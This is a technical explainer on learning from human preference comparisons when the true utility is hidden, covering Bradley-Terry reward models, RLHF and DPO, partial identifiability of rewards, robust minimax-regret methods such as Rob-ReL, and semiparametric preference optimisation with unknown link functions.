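# Learning from human feedback when the human's utility is unknown: preference learning and robust decision making

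## Learning from comparisons when the utility is hidden

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from the choices they make. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to get a high numerical score, called the reward. Traditionally a designer wrote the reward by hand, which is hard to do well because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a well-run household, and a system that maximises a flawed formula tends to exploit the flaws. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to two groups that in 2011 independently proposed learning the goal from qualitative feedback, such as the judgement that one behaviour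 is better than another.

Utility, written u, is a number for how good an outcome is to a person, and differences in utility express strength of preference. The method aims at utility, but the learner sees only the person's choices. The question is how well it can serve the person with that information.

### From one choice to a trained policy

Suppose someone asks a language model how to treat a minor burn, receives two answers, x and y, and picks x. The developer stores the question, both answers and which one was picked. That record would be the same whether x was slightly better worded or y would have made the burn worse.

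To get from such records to a utility, the developer needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that people choose with some randomness, and that they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A link function turns a difference in utility into the probability of choosing one option over the other. In the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which economists know as the binary logit, the link function is logistic:

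P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

The inverse temperature β measures how reliably choices follow utility. With β = 1 and a utility gap of 0.847, the person picks x with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.847)) ≈ 0.70. With β = 3 and the same gap, the probability rises to 0.93. The probability depends only on the product of β and the gap, so a 70% choice rate fits β = 1 with a gap of 0.847 just as well as β = 2 with half that gap.

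The developer next fits a reward model, a function r (in practice a neural network) that scores responses and stands in for the utility during training. The developer chooses r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, with β set to 1. If the same person compared x and y a hundred times and picked x seventy times, the best fit would score x higher than y by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, because the formula uses only differences between scores.

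*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that preference datasets typically hold only one comparison for any given pair of responses. Fitting to that comparison alone would push the gap between the two responses' rewards towards infinity. The gap stays finite largely because one network has to score many similar responses at once. The strength of preference in a reward model therefore comes mostly from generalisation across responses, and very little from repeated choices between the same pair.

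The last step trains the policy, a rule giving the probability of each response in each situation. Training starts from a reference policy, usually the language model after it has learned to imitate good demonstrations. It then raises the average score r while subtracting a penalty: λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the exact solution for a fixed prompt:

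π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Here π_ref is the reference policy and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If the reference policy produces the two answers to the burn question equally often, then with a score gap of 0.847 and λ = 1, the trained policy gives answer x 70% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it gives x more than 99.9% of the time. The person's choices are the same in both cases, and only λ, which the developer picks, differs.

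The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a limited range of responses. Its scores for very different responses are unreliable, and hard optimisation will exploit the errors (reward over-optimisation). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its derivation uses the same Bradley-Terry assumption and the same formula for π*, so it still has the problem of the hidden utility.

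The pipeline can still work well in practice. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite a 2022 result in which human raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training. But they stress that the learned score is a proxy reward, which training optimises in place of the true utility.

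### Why a ranking is not enough

A ranking is enough to choose the better of two answers for one person. If the decision involves chance, a trade-off or more than one person, we also need to know how strongly each person prefers one option to another.

A policy that draws its responses at random is a gamble, and comparisons of individual outcomes may not reveal which gamble a person prefers. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives an example with three outcomes, in which people always choose the best over the middle one and the middle one over the worst. Utilities of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these choices, and so do utilities of 1, 0 and −0.5. A coin flip between the best and worst outcomes is worth −0.25 under the first set of utilities and +0.25 under the second, while the middle outcome is worth 0 under both. More comparisons of the same three outcomes therefore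 cannot determine whether the coin flip is better than getting the middle outcome for certain.

Decision theorists usually solve this problem by asking about gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Answers like this determine her utility function except for the choice of a zero point and a unit. RLHF datasets usually don't contain such questions.

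Trade-offs arise because one policy answers many prompts, and training that improves some answers may worsen others. Whitfill and Slocum compare two models on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 on their scale. Model B has better style on the other two prompts, worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better by 99.6 in total. From this they prove that no algorithm that sees only win-loss labels can pick the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of feasible models. The theorem matters in practice because training apparently can't, or at least doesn't, improve every answer at once. In one DPO run, 27% of the 100 held-out examples they tracked ended with a higher loss than they had at the start.

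RLHF gets more than a ranking from its labels, because the Bradley-Terry model estimates strength of preference from how often people choose one response over another. *ResponseRank* (2025) takes a similar view, that the labels are mainly ordinal but the fitted utility differences still become meaningful measures of strength. Whitfill and Slocum argue that frequency is a poor guide to importance. Nearly everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. Both choice rates are near 100%, so the model treats the two improvements as about equally important.

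The logistic link supports their argument here. A utility gap of 5 gives a choice probability of 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%, so a hundred comparisons will often show a hundred wins in either case. Choices carry information about strength only where people are unsure enough to choose both ways. Whitfill and Slocum's experiment is less decisive. Five labelers stated how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on those amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The comparison favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of label used in the test, but it does show that the amounts contain information that choices miss.

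With several people, strength of preference also matters because the option that most of them prefer can have the lower total utility. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) restates John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which gives conditions under which a group must rank options by the sum of its members' utilities. The conditions are that each person and the group as a whole rank gambles by expected utility, that the group's ranking treats people symmetrically, and that the group is indifferent whenever every member is. If two people gain 0.1 each from x and a third loses 0.9, a majority favours x even though total utility falls by 0.7.

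However, adding different people's utilities requires a common unit, and neither choices nor gambles provide one. Two travellers with identical preferences over the three cities may differ enormously in how much they care. Anyone who sums utilities must therefore assume a common scale. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1. This is convenient for proofs, but it is also a judgement about how much one person's strong feelings may count.

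### Four kinds of ignorance

Wang, Liu and Jin prove that a learner can find a nearly optimal policy from comparisons, with no more trial and error in the environment than ordinary reinforcement learning needs, if three conditions hold. The learner must know the link function, the link's slope must stay above some positive minimum so that a larger gap in reward always shows up in the choice rate, and the true reward must belong to the class of functions that the learner considers. The number of comparisons in their bound grows with the inverse square of that minimum slope. Most difficulties with a hidden utility arise because one of these conditions fails or because the data are too sparse to exploit them. It helps to distinguish four cases, because their remedies differ.

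Many utilities may fit the data, as in the coin-flip example and in any dataset that leaves some responses uncompared. The feasible set is the set of all utilities consistent with the feedback. The learner can ask better questions, or choose a policy that does tolerably well under every utility in this set.

Sometimes the link function is unknown. Under the logistic link with β = 1, a choice rate of 70% implies a utility gap of 0.847. Under a linear link, where the choice rate is one half plus the utility gap, the same 70% implies a gap of 0.2. For a single pair, rescaling the utilities can remove this difference. With three or more outcomes, two links may imply different ratios between the gaps, which can change which gamble is better.

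A third problem arises when the reward class is wrong or the labels are corrupted. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that, for any three responses x, y and z, the odds of choosing x over z equal the odds of x over y times the odds of y over z. If people choose x over y 70% of the time (odds of 7 to 3) and y over z 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), they must choose x over z 90.3% of the time (odds of 28 to 3). If the true rate is 80%, no assignment of scores reproduces all three rates. Pukdee and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the fit then converges to the member of the model family closest to the true choice rates in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often the dataset contains it. The result therefore depends on which pairs the developer asked about. Labels can also be corrupted. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, mentions labelers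 who are inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, and their choices need not track any utility that the developer wants to serve.

Finally, there may be no single utility to find. One person can choose x over y, y over z and z over x when a different feature dominates each comparison. Different people may also disagree. The standard pipeline pools their choices and fits one reward model, which Gölz and colleagues describe as the utility of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's comparisons.

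In practice these cases are hard to tell apart. Suppose a thousand people each compare x with y once, and 700 pick x. They could all share a utility gap of 0.847 and choose noisily, or 700 could firmly prefer x and 300 firmly prefer y. Both populations produce the same dataset and the same fitted reward model, but in the second, a policy that always answers x will fail 300 people.

### Yardsticks and guarantees

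A learner that can't identify the utility can still specify a set of utilities or rewards to protect against, called the ambiguity set. This may be the feasible set or a region around a fitted reward model. Three criteria recur in the literature.

- Worst-case value is the value of a policy under whichever utility in the ambiguity set is least favourable to it.
- Worst-case regret is the largest gap, over the utilities in the set, between the value of the best available policy under that utility and the value of the chosen policy under the same utility.
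- Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves.

A guarantee also depends on what it assumes about the person's true utility, and "robust" and "agnostic" methods differ in this assumption. A robust method protects against every utility in a set, so its guarantee covers the actual person only if their utility is in that set. This makes the size of the set hard to choose, because a small set may leave out the true utility and a large one makes the policy hedge against utilities that nobody has.

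An agnostic guarantee holds even if the truth lies outside the model class. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) defines the goal as finding the best policy in a given class, which may not contain an optimal one. This definition follows the one for ordinary classification, where the learner must, with high probability, return a rule whose error rate is at most ε above that of the best rule in the class, whatever process generated the data. If the best rule errs 30% of the time and ε is one percentage point, the guarantee is only that the returned rule errs at most 31% of the time.

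This guarantee is harder to extend to a hidden utility. A classifier's mistakes can be counted on labelled examples, and in Li's setting the environment supplies rewards, but a learner that sees only comparisons can't measure its shortfall in utility. Unless it assumes some link between utility and choice, its agnostic guarantee has to be about something observable, such as the share of comparisons that a policy wins. A policy can win most of its comparisons and still have a large shortfall in utility if it does badly on the prompt that matters most.

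## Which utilities fit the comparisons

A robust method naturally starts from the feasible set, the set of utilities that fit the comparisons. More feedback makes this set smaller, but no amount of data narrows it to a single utility. Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the learner will use the set for.

### From feedback to constraints

Suppose a person's utilities for three options, A, B and C, lie between 0 and 1. Before any feedback, every triple of numbers in that range is possible. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, translate each piece of feedback into the set of utilities that it allows. The feasible set is the intersection of these sets, so new feedback can shrink it but never enlarge it. Three common kinds of feedback look like this:

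- A hard preference for A over B allows {u : u(A) ≥ u(B)}, which is half of the original cube.
- A Bradley-Terry choice probability q allows {u : u(A) − u(B) = ln(q/(1 − q))/β}. With β = 1 and q = 0.6, the gap must be 0.405, which leaves a thin slice of the cube.
- A demonstration, in which a person who chooses optimally takes A while B and C are also available, allows {u : u(A) ≥ u(B) and u(A) ≥ u(C)}. It leaves the order of B and C open.

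The Bradley-Terry constraint requires the exact choice probability, which we can get only from repeated choices. A single noisy choice doesn't rule out any utility, because the model gives every choice some positive probability under all of them. Constraints can also conflict. With β = 1 and utilities between 0 and 1, the model can't produce a choice rate above about 73%. If the person picks A over B 90% of the time, the feasible set is empty, and β, the bounds or the link function must be wrong.

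In sequential tasks, such as steering a robot, the learner tries to infer a reward for each step. The total reward over a trajectory (a sequence of situations and actions) then serves as the utility. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as the distance to a goal and contact with lava. If people choose without error, each comparison of two trajectories rules out all the weights on one side of a plane in the space of possible weights. Emergency stops and corrections to a robot's trajectory rule out weights in the same way. A demonstration provides many such constraints at once, because the demonstrated trajectory must be at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point.

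In a small grid world, five demonstrations left a smaller feasible region than five pieces of any other single type of feedback, and five emergency stops left the largest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region because they can rank any two trajectories, including two poor ones, whereas demonstrations only compare the best trajectory with the rest.

### What unlimited data leaves open

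A reward is partially identifiable if several candidate rewards would fit even unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) shows which candidates remain for the common kinds of feedback. Two ways of changing a reward recur in its theorems.

Potential shaping adds a bonus for entering a situation and a charge for leaving it. If action a leads from situation s to situation s′, the new reward is

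R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function of the situation and γ is the factor by which the learner discounts later rewards. Over a complete trajectory the bonuses and charges cancel, except for −Φ at the starting point. If Φ is the same at every starting point, all totals shift by the same constant and no comparison of complete trajectories changes.

Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's expected reward fixed. For example, if an action has two equally likely results, its expected reward is 0.5 whether the first result is worth 1 and the second 0, or the first 0 and the second 1. An observer who sees only which actions a person takes can't tell these two reward functions apart.

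| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry choice probabilities (known β) between trajectory fragments of any length | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| The same probabilities, between complete trajectories | Shaping, and the rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete trajectories | Shaping, unreachable steps and the unit of measurement |
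| Error-free choices between trajectory fragments | Impossible steps and the unit; in some environments, everything about single-step rewards except their order and sign |
| Behaviour in which better actions are more likely, with known β | Shaping and redistribution |
| Optimal behaviour in every situation | Everything except which actions are optimal |

The table shows that people who make mistakes can provide more information about their utility than people who don't. How often someone makes mistakes reflects the gap in utility between two options, while someone who never makes mistakes picks A over B every time, whether the gap is 0.01 or 1. Skalse and colleagues caution that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times. RLHF datasets rarely repeat a pair, so the table's top rows are an upper limit on what those datasets could reveal.

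### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues also give a test for whether ambiguity about the reward matters. It doesn't matter for a given use if every candidate reward that fits the data leads to the same result. For instance, optimal behaviour leaves the sizes of rewards almost entirely undetermined, but a learner that only has to behave optimally in the same environment doesn't need them.

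The same is true of someone who is still learning what they like, such as a viewer who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) assumes only that the viewer's average shortfall per choice approaches zero over time. An observer can then do almost as well as the viewer by copying the viewer's latest choice. But no method can guarantee accurate estimates of the rewards themselves, however long the observer watches.

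In RLHF, the standard example is a constant added to all the scores for one prompt. It doesn't change which answer scores highest, and it cancels out of the formula for the trained policy because it multiplies the numerator and the normalising constant Z by the same factor. But developers also use reward models to filter training data, keeping the highest-scoring responses across many prompts. In that case, the constant can change which prompts' responses are kept.

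*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much selection across prompts worsens when a reward model's scores are shifted by a different constant for each prompt. The study took 378 prompts with four responses each, all rated by humans for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% of all responses that a reward model scored highest. It then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the model's average score on separately generated responses to the same prompt. This subtraction preserves every ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six reward models in the main analysis, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Selection by the original scores had produced averages of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection, so the model with the largest drop lost most of its gain over random selection.

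Three of the six models had learned from pairwise preferences, which don't determine the constants, but they still lost between 0.15 and 0.33 points. Their constants must have contained useful information, presumably because a single network scores all prompts and generalises across them. The Bradley-Terry fit doesn't guarantee this, so collecting the missing information is more dependable. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained a model to match each prompt's average rating, the responses it selected were rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by an otherwise identical model without that target. Its accuracy within prompts was slightly lower, at 75.3% against 76.1%.

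A change of environment can also make harmless ambiguity harmful. For example, the action with two equally likely results could have rewards of 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. In a new environment where the first result occurs 90% of the time, the action is worth 0.9 under one candidate and 0.1 under the other. A learner choosing between this action and a certain 0.5 then can't tell which is better. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the two environments differ, rewards that fit the original behaviour equally well can give an action any expected value. The proof requires rewards that may depend on an action's result as well as on the action.

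Choice probabilities between trajectories avoid this problem because they rule out redistribution. However, they don't determine the rewards for unreachable steps, which may become reachable in a new environment. Larian and colleagues prove a related result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If the trajectories available in one environment never differ in some combination of features, feedback from that environment can't determine how much that combination matters. Their example uses two grid layouts with the same features. A reward learned in the first layout works in both, but some rewards consistent with feedback from the second fail in the first.

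### What the ambiguity costs

A single candidate utility that leads to a different result is enough to fail the test of Skalse and colleagues, even if the difference is trivial. Lazzati and Metelli replace the pass-or-fail result with a number. They describe an application by the set of outputs the learner can choose from and a loss L(u, x), which measures how bad output x is if u is the true utility. The loss can be regret if the output is a policy, or distance from the true value if the output is an estimate of how strongly someone prefers one thing to another.

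The loss has to fit the application, because the plain distance between two rewards can be misleading about whether they lead to the same choices. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that two rewards can be arbitrarily far apart and still induce the same preferences, or arbitrarily close and induce opposite ones. With two options, for example, the rewards (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are very close but favor different options, while (0.01, 0) and (100, 0) are far apart but favor the same one.

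Most existing methods pick some utility from the feasible set F and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the output with the smallest worst-case loss:

x* = argmin over x of [ max over u in F of L(u, x) ]

When the loss is regret, choosing x* to minimize the worst-case loss is the minimax regret rule. The worst-case loss of x*, which is the smallest that any choice can guarantee, is the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the application.

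Return to the person with utilities between 0 and 1, who prefers A to B and B to C. Would an even lottery on A and C be better than B? The difference in value is

d(u) = ½u(A) + ½u(C) − u(B)

If B is as bad as C, the utilities could be (1, 0, 0), which gives d = 0.5. If B is as good as A, they could be (1, 1, 0), which gives d = −0.5. Every value of d in between is also possible, so the best robust estimate is the midpoint, 0, and the uninformativeness is 0.5. Without the two preferences, d could have been anything from −1 to 1, so the preferences halved the uninformativeness but did not determine the sign of d. As in the earlier coin-flip example, more error-free comparisons won't help.

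Noisy choices would help. Suppose β = 1 and the person picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 55% of the time. The utility gaps are then 0.405 and 0.201, so d = ½(0.405 − 0.201) = 0.102 and the uninformativeness falls to zero. But d depends on the assumed β, and with β = 2 it would be 0.051.

If the learner only has to choose one of the three options, the original two preferences are enough. A is at least as good as B and C under every feasible utility, so choosing A has no regret and the uninformativeness is zero. But a learner that picks an arbitrary feasible utility can still fail. Utilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) fit both preferences and make all the options equally good, so a learner that adopted them might choose C. If the true utilities are (1, 0, 0), that choice has a regret of 1.

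Lazzati and Metelli prove that this gap can be as large as the problem allows, with zero loss for a robust choice and the largest possible loss for an arbitrary feasible reward. When the loss behaves like a distance, however, robustness cuts the worst-case loss by at most half. In the lottery example, choosing an arbitrary feasible utility might give d = 0.5 when the true value is −0.5, an error of 1 compared with 0.5 for the robust choice.

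Sometimes the learner must give a reward function to another system that does the planning. The best robust reward may then lie outside the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli's example has three actions and two feasible rewards, (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). A planner given either one will take an action worth nothing under the other. A reward that makes the third action uniquely best guarantees 0.5 in both cases, although it contradicts the feedback and so can't be the person's actual reward. Adding every weighted average of the two rewards to the feasible set doesn't help, because none of them makes the third action uniquely best.

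### Rob-ReL

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another under an unknown reward. It accepts comparisons of trajectories, comparisons of policies, and demonstrations that fall short of optimal by no more than a known amount.

The algorithm first uses recorded trajectories to estimate how often each policy takes each action in each situation. The difference in value between the two policies can then be written as a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. To use demonstrations, the algorithm must also explore the environment where they took place to estimate how well the best policy could do there. It then searches the feasible set for the smallest and largest possible differences, m and M. Both searches are convex problems, so an iterative method can solve them without getting stuck in a local optimum. The algorithm returns the midpoint, (M +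 m)/2, as its estimate and half the width, (M − m)/2, as its error bound.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate's error exceeds the uninformativeness by at most ε, and the reported bound is within ε of the true uninformativeness. The number of recorded trajectories needed per policy grows at most in proportion to SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, H the number of steps, and ξ the margin by which at least one reward satisfies all the constraints. Halving ε can therefore multiply the number of trajectories needed by about 4, and doubling H can multiply it by about 32.

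An experiment with Rob-ReL simulates a person, Alice, who values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The items lie on a three-lane road, and Rob-ReL must estimate how much she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. From one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons, Rob-ReL found a possible range of −0.62 to 1.02. It returned an estimate of 0.2 with an error bound of 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by 1.64. The actual error was 0.19, but the range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback were not enough to establish which policy Alice prefers. The simulation used exact policies and feedback that was always consistent with her reward, so it did not test how the method handles human errors.

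Such errors matter because the guarantee assumes that the true reward is in the feasible set. A learner can always lower the measured uninformativeness by assuming that people choose more accurately, but Lazzati and Metelli note that this increases the error from modeling the person wrongly, which the learner can't measure. Suppose that in the lottery example each stated preference could be wrong by up to 0.1 in utility. The uninformativeness for the lottery then rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and choosing A is no longer perfectly safe, because it has a regret of 0.2 if the utilities are (0.8, 0.9, 1).

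The bounds on utility also matter. If utilities could range from 0 to 10, the same two preferences would leave an uninformativeness of 5. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) discuss bounds in a later paper on demonstrations, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. They point out that without any bounds, the worst-case regret of every policy can be infinite, and that it is unclear what bias a given choice of bounds introduces. They add that robust planning can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute, and propose planning with an average of the feasible rewards instead.

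## When the link between utility and choice is unknown

In the lottery example, assuming β = 2 instead of 1 halved the lottery's estimated advantage, but the lottery was still the better choice. A link with the wrong shape, however, can reverse the decision.

### Two links, two decisions

Wang, Liu and Jin prove this with three outcomes. People choose the best outcome over the middle one 70% of the time, the middle one over the worst 80% of the time, and the best over the worst 90.3% of the time. A logistic link with β = 1 and a piecewise-linear link both fit these rates. Under the piecewise-linear link, the choice rate rises by one percentage point for every 0.01 difference in utility up to a difference of 0.3, and about half as fast after that.

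The learner must choose between the middle outcome and a gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst.

| | Logistic link | Piecewise-linear link |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the best outcome | 0.847 | 0.2 |
| Utility of the middle outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of the worst outcome | −1.386 | −0.3 |
| Value of the gamble | −0.024 | +0.005 |

The middle outcome is better under the logistic link and the gamble is better under the other one. Repeating the three comparisons a million times would not help, because both links already fit the exact choice rates. (The published proof has the gamble's two probabilities the other way round, which would make the middle outcome better under both links.)

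The two links are quite similar and disagree only about gambles with a 60% to 62% chance of the best outcome, so a wrong choice loses only about 1% of the utility difference between the best and worst outcomes. If the learner knows only that the link is increasing, it can infer from the three choice rates that the lower gap is larger than the upper one, but nothing more about their ratio. Utilities of 0.1, 0 and −0.9 would then fit too, with a link that reaches 70% at a gap of 0.1, 80% at 0.9 and 90.3% at 1. Under these utilities, a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome is worth −0.1, compared with +0.40 under the logistic fit. A feasible set that allows for every increasing link therefore doesn't settle whether to take a gamble with a 50% to 100% chance of the best outcome.

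Even a learner that knows the link cannot always infer how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the coin-flip example from the start, which Wang, Liu and Jin also use, people never make mistakes, so the link is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 when the utility gap changes sign. The size of the gap doesn't affect their choices, so the learner can't infer it from them.

This is why their positive result requires a known link with a minimum slope. Their bound on the number of comparisons includes the inverse square of that slope as a factor. For a logistic link with β = 1, this factor is about 23,000 if utility gaps can reach 5, and about 490 million if they can reach 10. Wang, Liu and Jin conjectured that a local measure of the slope would be enough. Ben Yahmed (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, shows that for one-step decisions the flat parts of a logistic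 link need not require so many comparisons, and that preferences can be as statistically efficient as direct observations of the reward. That result still assumes Bradley-Terry choices. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) also assumes a known link, although it allows for imperfect feedback from several sources.

### Learning the policy directly

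Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, does not assume that the link between utility and choice is known. Kallus starts from the premise that the learner needs a good policy and can get one without fully recovering the utility.

Kallus defines the best policy as the one with the highest average utility among all policies within a fixed divergence from the reference policy. With KL divergence, it has the same form as the trained policy in RLHF, but with the true utility u in place of the reward model:

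π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(u(y)/λ) / Z

The divergence budget now determines λ. Taking logarithms gives

u(y) = λ·h(y) + λ·ln Z, where h(y) = ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y))

The term with Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

u(y₁) − u(y₀) = λ·t, where t = h(y₁) − h(y₀)

If F is the unknown link, the probability of choosing y₁ over y₀ is F(λt). Since F is unknown, we can absorb λ into it and write the probability as G(t), where G is another unknown increasing function.

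The number t is called the index. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and the best policy gives them 70% and 30% of the time, then t = ln(0.7/0.5) − ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.847. Every candidate policy implies an index for every comparison in the dataset. If the best policy is among the candidates, the choice probabilities are some increasing function G of its index. Economists call this a single-index model, because the two options affect the choice only through one number. They have estimated such models since the 1980s, usually to find a few coefficients. Kallus lets the index come from any class of policies, including neural networks. DPO uses the same derivation but fixes G as the logistic function.

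The learner can find the index only up to a positive multiple, but the divergence budget determines the scale. Suppose the learner finds an index of 1.69 in the example above, twice the correct value. The implied policy gives the two answers 84% and 16% of the time. If the budget is a KL divergence of 0.082 from the reference policy, this policy exceeds it, and shrinking the index until the policy meets the budget restores the correct 70% and 30%.

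### Why a richer set of comparisons helps

An unknown link could still hide more than the scale. If one index is a curved increasing function m of another, a suitable link can undo the curve, and both will fit the choices equally well. Kallus rules this out by using three responses to the same prompt. The gap between the first and third must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps, and this holds for both indices. So if the smaller gaps are a and b,

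m(a + b) = m(a) + m(b)

This is Cauchy's functional equation. If it holds for all gaps in an interval around zero, its only increasing solutions are straight lines through zero, so the two indices differ only in scale.

Wang, Liu and Jin's example gives only one such equation. Switching from the piecewise-linear fit to the logistic fit changes the gaps from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.847, 1.386 and 2.233. In both fits, the first two gaps add up to the third. But the first gap grows by a factor of 4.24 and the second by 4.62, so m is not linear.

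More outcomes would show which link is right. Suppose we find a series of responses in which people choose each one over the next 60% of the time. Equal choice rates mean equal utility gaps under any strictly increasing link, so we can measure other gaps in these steps, and smaller steps would make the measurements more precise. In the example, the upper gap is 2.09 steps long and the lower one 3.42 under the logistic fit, while they are 2 and 3 steps long under the piecewise-linear fit. We can test this by comparing responses three steps apart, where the logistic link predicts a choice rate of 77.1% and the piecewise-linear link predicts 80%.

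Kallus's theorem requires the comparisons to be rich enough for this. For every gap in the index's range and every sufficiently small second gap, some prompt must have three responses with those two gaps, and all three pairs must have a chance of appearing in the data, so two possible responses per prompt are never enough. A dataset with only one comparison per prompt can meet this requirement, but the learner then depends on the policy class to carry information from one prompt to another.

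This way of measuring utility gaps also works only if the same link applies to every comparison. If people judge style more reliably than medicine, a 60% choice rate means a smaller utility gap for style than for medicine. Allowing for an unknown link therefore doesn't resolve Whitfill and Slocum's objection about spelling mistakes and dangerous medical advice. If people avoid both at the same rate, a common link of any shape implies that both matter equally.

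Kallus considers a weaker assumption, under which each comparison may have its own link as long as the better response is always chosen more than half the time. Econometricians have studied this case since 1975 with maximum-score estimators, which find the index whose sign agrees with the most choices. But the choices then show only which response is better, so the relative sizes of the index remain unknown unless it has a very simple form, such as a weighted sum of known features. Kallus still sees some value in the approach, because the resulting policy is at least the best one for some utility that ranks each pair correctly.

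### Three ways to fit the policy

Kallus proposes three learners for the case of a common link. A toy dataset of four comparisons shows how they work. Each candidate policy's index orders the comparisons, from the one where it most favours the first response to the one where it most favours the second. In one candidate's order, people chose the first response, the second, the first and the second. In another candidate's order, the same choices read first, first, second, second.

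The profiled learner gives each candidate the increasing link that suits it best. For the first candidate, the best-fitting probabilities of choosing the second response are 0, ½, ½ and 1, which give the observed choices a probability of ¼. For the other candidate they are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the choices have probability 1, so the learner prefers that candidate. (With only four comparisons such a perfect fit would mean little.)

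The orthogonalised learner estimates the choice rate at each value of the index by averaging the choices in comparisons with similar index values. Kallus constructs the objective so that errors in this estimated link affect the policy only through products of small errors, so errors of 0.1 contribute roughly 0.01. The objective doesn't distinguish an index from its negative, and the wrong sign would produce a policy that selects the worst responses. The learner fixes the sign afterwards by checking that a higher index goes with more choices of the second response.

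The ranking learner doesn't estimate a link. It takes every pair of comparisons in which people chose the first response in one and the second response in the other, and counts how many of these pairs the index ranks correctly. In the toy dataset, the first candidate gets three of the four pairs right and the other gets all four. Because the learner ranks comparisons against each other, it learns about the sizes of the gaps as well as their signs.

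Kallus proves that the profiled learner converges to the best policy as the data grow, but does not show how fast. Kallus also bounds the error of the orthogonalised and ranking learners. For simple policy classes, both bounds shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. In one richer class that Kallus uses to compare the two, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/4) for the orthogonalised learner and n^(−1/12) for the ranking learner, so halving it takes 16 times as much data for the first and 4,096 times as much for the second.

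Both rates require the link's slope to stay above some positive minimum, so Wang, Liu and Jin's slope condition is still needed even though the link is unknown. They also require the best policy to be in the class. If it isn't, the single-index form still describes the choices, but each learner moves towards its own best approximation, and Kallus proves no bound on how bad that approximation can be.

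### Tests with simulated choices

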